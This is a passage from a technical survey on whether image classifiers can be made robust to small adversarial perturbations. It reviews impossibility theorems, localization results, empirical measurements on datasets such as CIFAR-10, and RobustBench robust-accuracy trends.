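3. The safe images fill the remaining volume, which is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class has a density of at most U, so the probability of a safe image is at most U times this volume.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so the bound is about 99.3%, even though ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions. But in this case the error rate is high even without an attack. The class fills the whole cube, so a classifier that assigns its label to at most half of the cube gets at least half of the class's images wrong.

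With U = 2, two classes can each fill half of the cube, so a perfect classifier is possible, but the bound is still 98.6%. For example, the classes could be pictures with above-average and below-average total brightness. In any dimension, the distance from a random picture to the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can nearly always cross it. The attack turns a slightly dark picture into a slightly bright one, so the true label also changes.

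The bound falls quickly as U grows. At ε = 1 it is 93% for U = 10 and 31% for U = 100, and beyond U = 145 it guarantees nothing. In high dimension, even a slight restriction on the images pushes U past 145. If a class of 32×32 colour images excludes 0.2% of the range of every value, and the images otherwise fill the cube evenly, U is 1/0.998^3,072, or about 470. If every value is limited to half of its range, U is 2^3,072. The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, which is 22.6.

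The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, the kind that link 4 concerns. For U = 2 and a budget of 8/255 per value, the sharpest form of the bound guarantees success on only about 6% of images, in any dimension. This figure can't be improved in general. If the true label depends only on whether the first value is above 0.5, an attacker can fool the perfect classifier only when that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images. High dimension alone therefore doesn't guarantee that small changes to each pixel will succeed, even when the images fill the entire cube.

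Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging the MNIST handwritten digits from 28×28 pixels to 56×56 and 112×112, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. With ordinary training, the larger images were much easier to attack. But the researchers proved that enlarging the digits b times multiplies by b the distance at which every classifier must have adversarial examples with a given probability. The ℓ2 length of the images also grows by a factor of b, so this limit on robustness stays the same relative to the image.

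The proof resembles the earlier argument about copied pixels. In terms of the cube theorem, the enlarged digits have a higher peak density U, which exactly cancels the benefit of a larger ε. With adversarial training, each doubling of the image's width doubled the change needed to fool the networks, as this result implies. Large images were therefore more vulnerable under ordinary training because of a weakness in that training, as was also the case in the later experiments with copied pixels on CIFAR-10.

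They then compared the 56×56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The number of values can't explain this difference, because it is nearly the same for both. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to complexity, since photographs vary in more ways and so probably have a lower U. However, the experiment compares trained networks, so it cannot show that the limit for the best possible classifier is lower for photographs.

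They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed. Every classification task has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. They add that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and that for complex images the limits may be far worse than intuition suggests.

### Every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about the distribution by counting every possible image equally. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images. For n×n images with h colour channels, they proved that less than a share 2·exp(−2c²) of any interesting class can withstand every change to

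2 + c·n·√h

of the values. For 32×32 colour images and c = 1.63, fewer than 1% of the images in the class withstand every change to 92 of the 3,072 values. For 224×224 images it takes 634 of 150,528 values, or 0.4%.

The proof uses a network in which two images are connected if they differ in exactly one value. In this network, any set that is not too small grows rapidly when all images within a few steps are added. If too many images in a class were safe, they and all the images an attacker could turn them into would outnumber the class. This is impossible, because an image is safe only if all those altered images stay in its class. The bound has the right order of magnitude, because a classifier that divides images by total brightness nearly matches it. With that classifier, at least 80% of the darker class of 224×224 images withstands any change to 17 values.

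An attack succeeds here if it changes the label, so the theorem covers every labelling, including one made by a person. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels images on a screen and leaves those that look like static unlabelled. At least half of all possible images look like static, so the labelled images form an interesting class. A small change can therefore turn most of them into images that the person would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford compare this to line drawings, where altering a few pixels can add a recognisable object.

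The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. There are about 10^7,398 possible 32×32 colour images, and almost all of them look like static. A trillion photographs would be a negligible share of these, so the theorem would still hold if every photograph were among the fewer than 1% of images that withstand the attack.

### When the true label changes too

| Result | Data | Needs an existing error? | What counts as a successful attack | Can the true label change? |
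|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Normal noise around one image | Yes, in noise | The classifier mislabels the altered copy | They assume not |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Yes | The classifier mislabels a point on the same sphere | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any distribution with concentration of measure | Yes | The classifier is wrong about the altered input's own label | Yes |
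| Fawzi and colleagues | Pictures from a smooth generator | No | The classifier's answer changes | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes in a cube with limited peak density | No | The answer differs from the original's true label | Yes |
| Dai and Gifford | All possible images, counted equally | No | The classifier's answer changes | Yes |

Theorems that assume the classifier already makes errors guarantee adversarial examples that are misclassified, but they do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The others apply to every way of dividing up the images, including the correct labelling, so when data meet their conditions, the true label is as fragile as any classifier's answer. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same concentration function to prove a theorem of each kind. The one that only requires the attacker to change the classifier's answer does not need an existing error,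 but the new answer may be correct.

This makes it hard to use the theorems that do not assume an existing error to explain why classifiers fail on photographs. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 does not turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a lorry. If the correct labels of most photographs stay the same under every change up to a given size, photographs cannot meet the conditions under which every labelling fails for changes of that size.

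The theorems that do need an error also depend on the images having concentration of measure. Without it, an error rate above zero need not put an error close to every image. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that people make some errors, such as confusing a badly written 5 with a 6, yet seem very robust to small changes.

### Localized classes

Pal and colleagues reversed the question and asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They proved that at least one class must be localized, meaning that most of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. (They call such a distribution "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

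Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of up to ε. Then for at least one class, the error rate under these changes is also at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label. An image of the class is classified correctly under all such changes only if every input within ε of it is in A, so at least a fraction 1−δ of the class lies inside A and at least ε from its edge.

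That inner part is tiny. A theorem of geometry, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, implies that adding a margin of width ε to a set in n dimensions increases the n-th root of its volume by at least ε times the n-th root of the volume of a ball of radius 1. The inner part plus this margin still fits inside A, and A fits inside the ball. It follows that

volume of the inner part ≤ (1−ε)ⁿ × volume of A.

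For ε = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the factor (1−ε)ⁿ is less than 10⁻⁶⁸. Yet this condition is less demanding than it sounds. Limiting every pixel value to 95% of its range reduces the volume of the cube by the same factor. (A constant answer can be robust too. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" has an error rate of 5% under any attack. In this case A is the whole ball.)

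Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes may occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least a fraction 1−δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of class k's images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

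The classifier gives the label k to every point within ε of Sₖ and not within ε of any other class's set. If an image in Sₖ is more than 2ε from all the other sets, then after a change of length up to ε it is still within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so the classifier labels it correctly. Under attack, the classifier can err only on images outside Sₖ, at most a share δ, and those within 2ε of another set, at most a share γ. If these shares are 2% and 3%, the error under attack is at most 5%.

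The classifier in this construction is robust because the sets are separated by 2ε, the same distance as for conflicting pairs in the matching problem. The construction never uses the sets' volume. Separation forces that volume to be small, because high-dimensional space has no room for large sets that are far apart.

One of their examples shows how localization avoids the earlier impossibility results. On a high-dimensional sphere, the images of one class are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from a point P. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly, and the two are equally common. The density of the first class is unbounded near P, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee. A linear classifier with its boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P makes no errors without an attack. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can fool it on a tenth of the first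 class and almost none of the second, so its robust error is about 5%. At a budget of 0.1, the whole first class is vulnerable.

The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one. It is therefore compatible with the computational lower bounds described earlier.

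## Whether image data meet the conditions of these results

The impossibility theorems and the result of Pal and colleagues lead to opposite conclusions, and which of them applies to photographs depends on how the photographs are distributed. No one can write down that distribution, but researchers have used the many available samples to estimate whether images have concentration of measure, how far apart the classes lie, and how little volume each class fills.

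### Searching for errors that are hard to reach

The theorems that start from an existing error apply only if every set of errors of a given size has a large neighbourhood, so a single set with a small neighbourhood is a counterexample. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for such sets in MNIST and CIFAR-10. For an error rate of 5%, for example, they looked for a set that contains at least 5% of the images and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's budget of it. A classifier that is wrong on exactly the best such set has the lowest robust error that concentration of measure allows at that error rate.

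There are far too many sets to check, so they considered only simple shapes. For ℓ∞ budgets, the search works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by how crowded their surroundings are, using the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour.
2. Take the most crowded images, typically 60–75% of the total, and group them into clusters.
3. Draw a box around each cluster and treat everything outside the boxes as errors.
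4. Adjust the share taken in step 2 until the errors make up the required percentage, then count how many held-out test images lie within the budget of an error.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary. The ℓ∞ distance from an image to this boundary is the score divided by ‖w‖₁, the same formula as for the budget needed to fool a linear classifier. They therefore looked for directions w with small ‖w‖₁ along which the images vary a lot.

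| Dataset and approximate error without an attack | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust error found with boxes | Lowest found with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.2 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
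| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On photographs, trained classifiers did much worse than the limit estimated by the box search. Madry and colleagues' 2018 adversarially trained network had an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 12.7% without an attack and 53% under attacks of up to 8/255. For a similar ordinary error rate, the box search found a set whose neighbourhood contained only 29% of the images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the two figures were close, at 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the search, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was near its limit. The flat boundary later lowered the MNIST estimate to 1.8%, so most of that apparent limit was due to the search method.

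The search can only overestimate the minimum robust error, because any set it finds has a robust error at least as high as the true minimum. A poor search therefore makes concentration of measure look stronger than it is. Prescott and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 784 independent normal coordinates, where the exact minimum is known. With an error rate of 5% and a budget of one standard deviation, that minimum is 26.0%. Their flat-boundary search gave 26.4%, while the box search gave 89.8%.

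Sampling error can occur in either direction, because a complicated shape may fit the training images by chance. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the neighbourhood found with boxes contained 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images. The table therefore uses figures from test images.

The ℓ∞ results are weaker evidence about photographs than they seem, because nearly any data, even television static, would pass this test. An ℓ∞ attacker can change a pixel's value only slightly, so errors that depend on a single pixel's value are enough to pass.

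The ℓ2 measurements are more informative. If pixels were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, at least 62% of images would be within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49 of any error set containing 5% of images. In CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.1% of images, with only 5.8% of images within the same distance of it. Photographs can differ this much from independent noise because their pixels vary together. For instance, overall brightness varies far more than it would if pixels were independent, so bright pictures can be far from dark ones.

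### Errors that a classifier would actually make

These searches ignore the labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that a set of errors that is hard to reach may be one that no trained classifier would have. With two normally distributed classes and an ℓ2 perturbation budget, the hardest set to reach at a low error rate lies on the side of one class farthest from the other. Any sensible classifier gets those images right and makes its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

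Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to images that people find ambiguous. The CIFAR-10H dataset records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. To compute an image's uncertainty score, Zhang and Evans started from 1, subtracted the share of people who chose the official label, and added the largest share for any other label. If an image's official label is "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 20% call it a dog, the score is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. About 400 images score above 1.2 and appear to have the wrong official label.

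The average score is below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust classifiers got wrong. When Zhang and Evans required the errors to have an average score of at least 0.17, the highest robust accuracy they found at 8/255 for classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8% fell from about 90% to 82%. The best classifier at the time reached 66%. This search also used boxes, so the true limit may be above 82%.

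So ambiguous images explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. In another experiment, Zhang and Evans took the classifier that Carmon and colleagues had trained with unlabelled images and let it decline to answer on the 2% most ambiguous images. Its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%, though skipping 2% of the images could have raised it by at most 1.2 points.

### The distance between classes

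All the limits so far assume that the classifier makes some errors without an attack. A classifier could avoid all errors, even under attack, if the classes were far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes. As in the matching problem, two images conflict only if they are at most twice the attack budget apart.

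| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After Yang and colleagues removed a few bad images, the smallest distance exceeded twice the usual budget in every dataset. SVHN had contained one picture twice with different labels and one very noisy picture, and Restricted ImageNet had contained three duplicated pairs and two noisy pictures. The CIFAR-10 training images have no conflicts at any budget below 0.106, or about 27/255.

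Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate under every change of up to r. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input, and it is robust for the same reason as the one Pal and colleagues built from separated sets. It relies on distances to the classes, which change by at most as much as the image does, so robustness does not require an abrupt or complicated function.

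This proves that a robust classifier exists for the images in the sample, which agrees with the optimal-transport bounds of zero at ordinary budgets. It does not provide a classifier for new images, because the construction needs the distance to every possible cat and every possible lorry. The nearest training image to a new cat may well be a lorry. The table shows that this lorry is at least 0.22 away in CIFAR-10, but the nearest training image of a cat could be further away.

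The test images also give some information about the whole distribution. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of new images lie that close to one. But this bound covers only the 50,000 training images, and a new image could still be close to a differently labelled image that nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the full distribution, and they infer one only by assuming that the samples represent it well.

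In high dimension, the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 values, and two unrelated images nearly always differ a lot in at least one. As with the optimal-transport bounds, a sample can therefore look well separated even when the classes are impossible to tell apart.

### How little of the cube a class fills

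The remaining condition concerns the volume that classes occupy. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues needs classes whose peak density is not too high, whereas a robust classifier with a useful margin generally needs at least one localized class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues already suspected in 2018 that photographs do not meet the theorem's condition. As resolution increases, neighbouring pixels become more alike, so the images occupy a smaller and smaller part of the cube. They argued that higher resolution should help a classifier and that the data might not be the cause of its vulnerability.

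Images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear to vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixel values. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates this number of directions, called the intrinsic dimension, using three methods that look at the neighbourhood of each image. The estimates were 13, 15 and 38 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixel values, and 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072. The methods disagree on which dataset varies in more directions. If images lay exactly on a surface with so few dimensions, their density in the cube would be infinite, and the cube theorem would not guarantee adversarial examples at any perturbation budget.

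Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured volume directly in June 2026, using three datasets of large images that they could shrink to any size. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which one made each picture.

For each class, they drew the box that just contains all its images. The sides of the box follow the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its images vary most, next most and so on. A box with sides parallel to the pixel axes would be much too large, because it would include pictures in which neighbouring pixels have unrelated values. With d the number of values in an image, the localization measure is

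λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

The volume is therefore e^(−λd), and a typical side has length e^(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ was 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would fall exponentially with dimension even if λ stayed fixed, and the rise in λ makes it fall faster.

| Dataset | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | All classes together, 32×32 | All classes together, 96×96 |
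|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

Most of this localization is common to all the classes. At 96×96, the box for all of ResynthDB has a λ of 2.46, against 2.70 for an average class. Pictures generally fill very little of the cube, and pictures from one generator fill only somewhat less per dimension than pictures from all ten. A high λ therefore doesn't show that the classes are separate, which is the other condition Pal and colleagues need for a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call that condition generally intractable to check for real images.

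The measurement also depends heavily on artificial variation. A box around 300 images is flat in all but 299 directions, so its volume in 27,648 dimensions is zero and λ is infinite. To avoid this, the researchers made at least 30,000 versions of the pictures in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They made 100 versions of each VegSeed photograph. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to reproduce the true distribution of seed photographs.

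Even 30,000 images barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions of a 96×96 color image, and a box around so few points is too thin in many directions. For independent noise, this thinness would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96×96 and almost nothing at 32×32, according to a standard formula for random matrices. The effect may be larger for 30,000 variants of only 300 photographs. The exact values of λ are therefore uncertain, but an error of 0.4 would explain only a fifth of the rise for VegSeed.

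### What the localization does to the cube theorem

A class that fits in a box of volume e^(−λd) must have a peak density U of at least e^(λd). The cube theorem then guarantees nothing until the ℓ2 change ε is longer than about

√(λd/π).

At λ = 0.80 and d = 3,072, the threshold is about 28, while two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. At λ = 2.91 and d = 27,648, it is 160, almost the length of the cube's diagonal, 166. The threshold exceeds the typical distance between random points whenever λ is above about 0.52. The lowest λ that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found for any class was 0.66, for photographs of pizza at 32×32.

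Real attacks need much smaller changes. The threshold of 28 corresponds to a mean squared change of about 0.25 per value, whereas the attacks in the same study succeeded with less than 0.001. The true class might extend beyond a box drawn around a few hundred photographs and their variants, which would lower U. But U would have to fall by many hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply to changes as small as those attackers use.

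### Attacks at four resolutions

Although the theorem does not apply, attacks became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the images in the three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size they trained four network designs (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and CLIP+MLP). Each design had four versions, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that first clean up the image, either by JPEG compression or by removing noise. This gave 16 networks per dataset and resolution, or 192 in total.

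They attacked each network by changing pictures in small steps that raised its error, and recorded the smallest mean squared change that altered the label of each correctly classified picture. Their summary figure is the change sufficient to alter the label of 90% of those pictures. The table gives this figure for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size. The lengths are calculated from these published figures as √(d × mean squared change), where d is three times the number of pixels.

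| Dataset | Measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| VegSeed | Total ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Food-30 | Total ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
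| ResynthDB | Total ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell between the smallest and largest images by about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and more than 20-fold for ResynthDB. The researchers suggest that the drop is largest for ResynthDB because telling generators apart relies on weaker cues than telling foods apart.

However, the total ℓ2 length of the attacks did not shrink, and for Food-30 it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the peak density stayed fixed as d grew, the cube theorem would guarantee adversarial examples at a fixed ℓ2 length, so the mean squared change would fall in proportion to 1/d. The number of values grew 39-fold between the smallest and largest pictures. The mean squared change fell in all three datasets, but by less than 39-fold, so it fell more slowly than the theorem would predict if its condition held.

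The length for VegSeed dips at 128×128 because the most robust network changed. It was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64×64 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the ResNet-50 alone, the length rises steadily from 1.7 to 4.6.

The pattern also does not hold for every network. On Food-30, fooling each of the 16 networks took a longer total change at 400×400 than at 64×64, but on ResynthDB, seven of the 16, all MobileNets or ResNets, could be fooled with a shorter one. The length for the adversarially trained MobileNet fell from 0.9 to 0.3, so for some networks attacks needed smaller changes at higher resolution by either measure.

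### Choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. If the classifier assigns every label at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, reaching a chosen label takes an extra length of roughly √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For 30 labels with equal shares, that is about 1.04 in any dimension, so it adds less to the mean squared change as d grows. The proof assumes the same limit on peak density as the original theorem, so it does not cover these datasets either.

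In their experiments, a targeted attack on Food-30 needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64×64, and 2.6 times at 400×400. The ratio also fell for VegSeed, from 3.8 to 2.2, but for ResynthDB it ended slightly higher than it began. When the changes are measured by length, the extra length needed for a targeted attack on Food-30 grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, whereas in the theorem it is constant. Targeted attacks did become easier per pixel as resolution increased, and the researchers found no pair of original and target labels for which an attack was practically unattainable.

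### What causes the trend

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the image data or the design of the networks causes the trend, but one argument limits how much the images can explain. A classifier for 400×400 pictures could first shrink them to 64×64 by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a mean squared change as against the small pictures. If averaging works as well as the study's own way of shrinking pictures, that minimum is about 31.5 × 10⁻⁵ for Food-30, more than five times what the best network trained directly on large pictures withstood. High resolution therefore does not force a classifier to become more fragile per pixel. The most accurate classifier may still be more fragile, because shrinking discards detail and the networks for small pictures were typically less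 accurate without an attack.

The vulnerability could instead come from what networks learn from the extra pixels. Haldar and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained to convergence on clusters of data that vary in only a few directions. In their model, each cluster also has a small random offset in the unused directions. Because these offsets help separate the training clusters, the network learns to respond to them, and an attacker can then change the input in those directions without altering the real signal. As the number of unused directions grows, the ℓ∞ change the attacker needs shrinks towards zero, while accuracy on ordinary data stays high. Haldar and colleagues expect the same effect in images with more resolution than useful detail.

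Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient grows with input size. This is another possible explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP+MLP resizes every picture to 224×224, so its network always receives the same number of values. With ordinary training on Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool it still fell more than 6-fold as picture size increased from 64×64 to 400×400. The attacker does, however, have more values to alter in the larger picture.

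The way the networks were trained may also have contributed. During adversarial training, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues limited the attack to 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped it as soon as the label changed. If the step size is an ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training picture changed by more than 2 in ℓ2 distance at any resolution. This limit allows a typical change of 0.018 per value at 64×64 but only 0.003 at 400×400, so the networks for large pictures would have trained against much weaker attacks per pixel. That could help explain why adversarial training did not remove the trend here, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that it let networks benefit from full-size photographs.

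## What trained classifiers and human vision show

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way since 2017, although every image has 3,072 values. If that number alone guaranteed that small changes could fool a classifier, as claimed in link 4, no training method could help and robust accuracy would have stayed near zero.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists nearly 100 networks for CIFAR-10. One with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. Madry and colleagues' 2017 adversarial training method raised robust accuracy to 44.04%. The current record is 73.71%, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

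| Year | Network | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

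Progress then stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 network first in June, and in July Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard.

Better network designs account for only part of the rise. The ordinary network in the first row uses a standard design, WideResNet-28-10. Wang and colleagues trained a network of the same design adversarially, using 20 million generated images, and it reached 67.31% robust accuracy. Both networks have the same design and number of input values, so the difference comes from training.

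ImageNet photographs, at the usual size of 224×224 pixels, have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and the pattern is similar. At a budget of 4/255, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a robust accuracy of 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s reached 29.22% in 2019 and 34.96% in 2020. A larger design reached 59.56% in 2023, and the best network in the table reaches 59.68%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the budget is half as large and there are many more classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

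Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of exactly the same design and found an average gap of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. But the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is not fixed. From Madry and colleagues' network to the current record, accuracy on unaltered images rose by more than 6 points while robust accuracy rose by almost 30.

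### Why these figures are upper bounds

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so the leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two of the four refine a method called projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Start with a random change within the budget.
2. Compute how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
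3. If any value has now moved by more than the budget, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2.

An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the published figure but not higher. Carmon and colleagues originally measured 62.5% for their network, and AutoAttack lowered this to 59.53%. MeanSparse, a modification of the record network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

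Some defences only make gradients useless to the attacker, which hides the adversarial examples without removing them. RobustBench therefore excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each input. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

One network on the CIFAR-10 list is proven to withstand every change of up to 8/255 on 32.24% of test images. AutoAttack fails on 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%, but always giving the same answer would yield just 10%, and no future attack can lower the guaranteed figure. This is enough to refute the claim that 3,072 dimensions make small changes succeed on almost every image.

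### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a score that is 0 if generated images are statistically just like real ones and rises as they differ more. For a network with p parameters and n training images, they fitted the loss with the formula

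L = A/p^α + B/n^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on image quality. In one version of the fit, E is about 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76. For a perfect generator it is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

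The formula was useful within the range of the experiments. It indicated that earlier researchers had used too few images and networks that were too large. With the same computation as the previous record, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. But the record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰.

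That is an extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks and one training method. A different method could have a different ceiling. The fit also does not measure the effect of dimension, because every image in the experiments had 3,072 values.

### When people also see a different class

A ceiling below 100% might mean that some altered images no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

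On average, the people classified roughly 64% of the altered images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly, so its overall accuracy would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They classed the remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. The rest did not clearly show anything. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

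A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a small picture shows, even though no two differently labelled CIFAR-10 photographs lie within twice that distance of each other. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs, but an attacker can turn a blurry deer into a picture that looks like a horse without coming near any horse in the dataset. The impossibility theorems that allow the true label to change may correctly describe such images, but these images make up a small share of the test set.

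The human figure of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling, but this is weak confirmation. Three people from the same team supplied the judgements, and the attack targeted a network because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. An attack designed for human vision might fool people more often.

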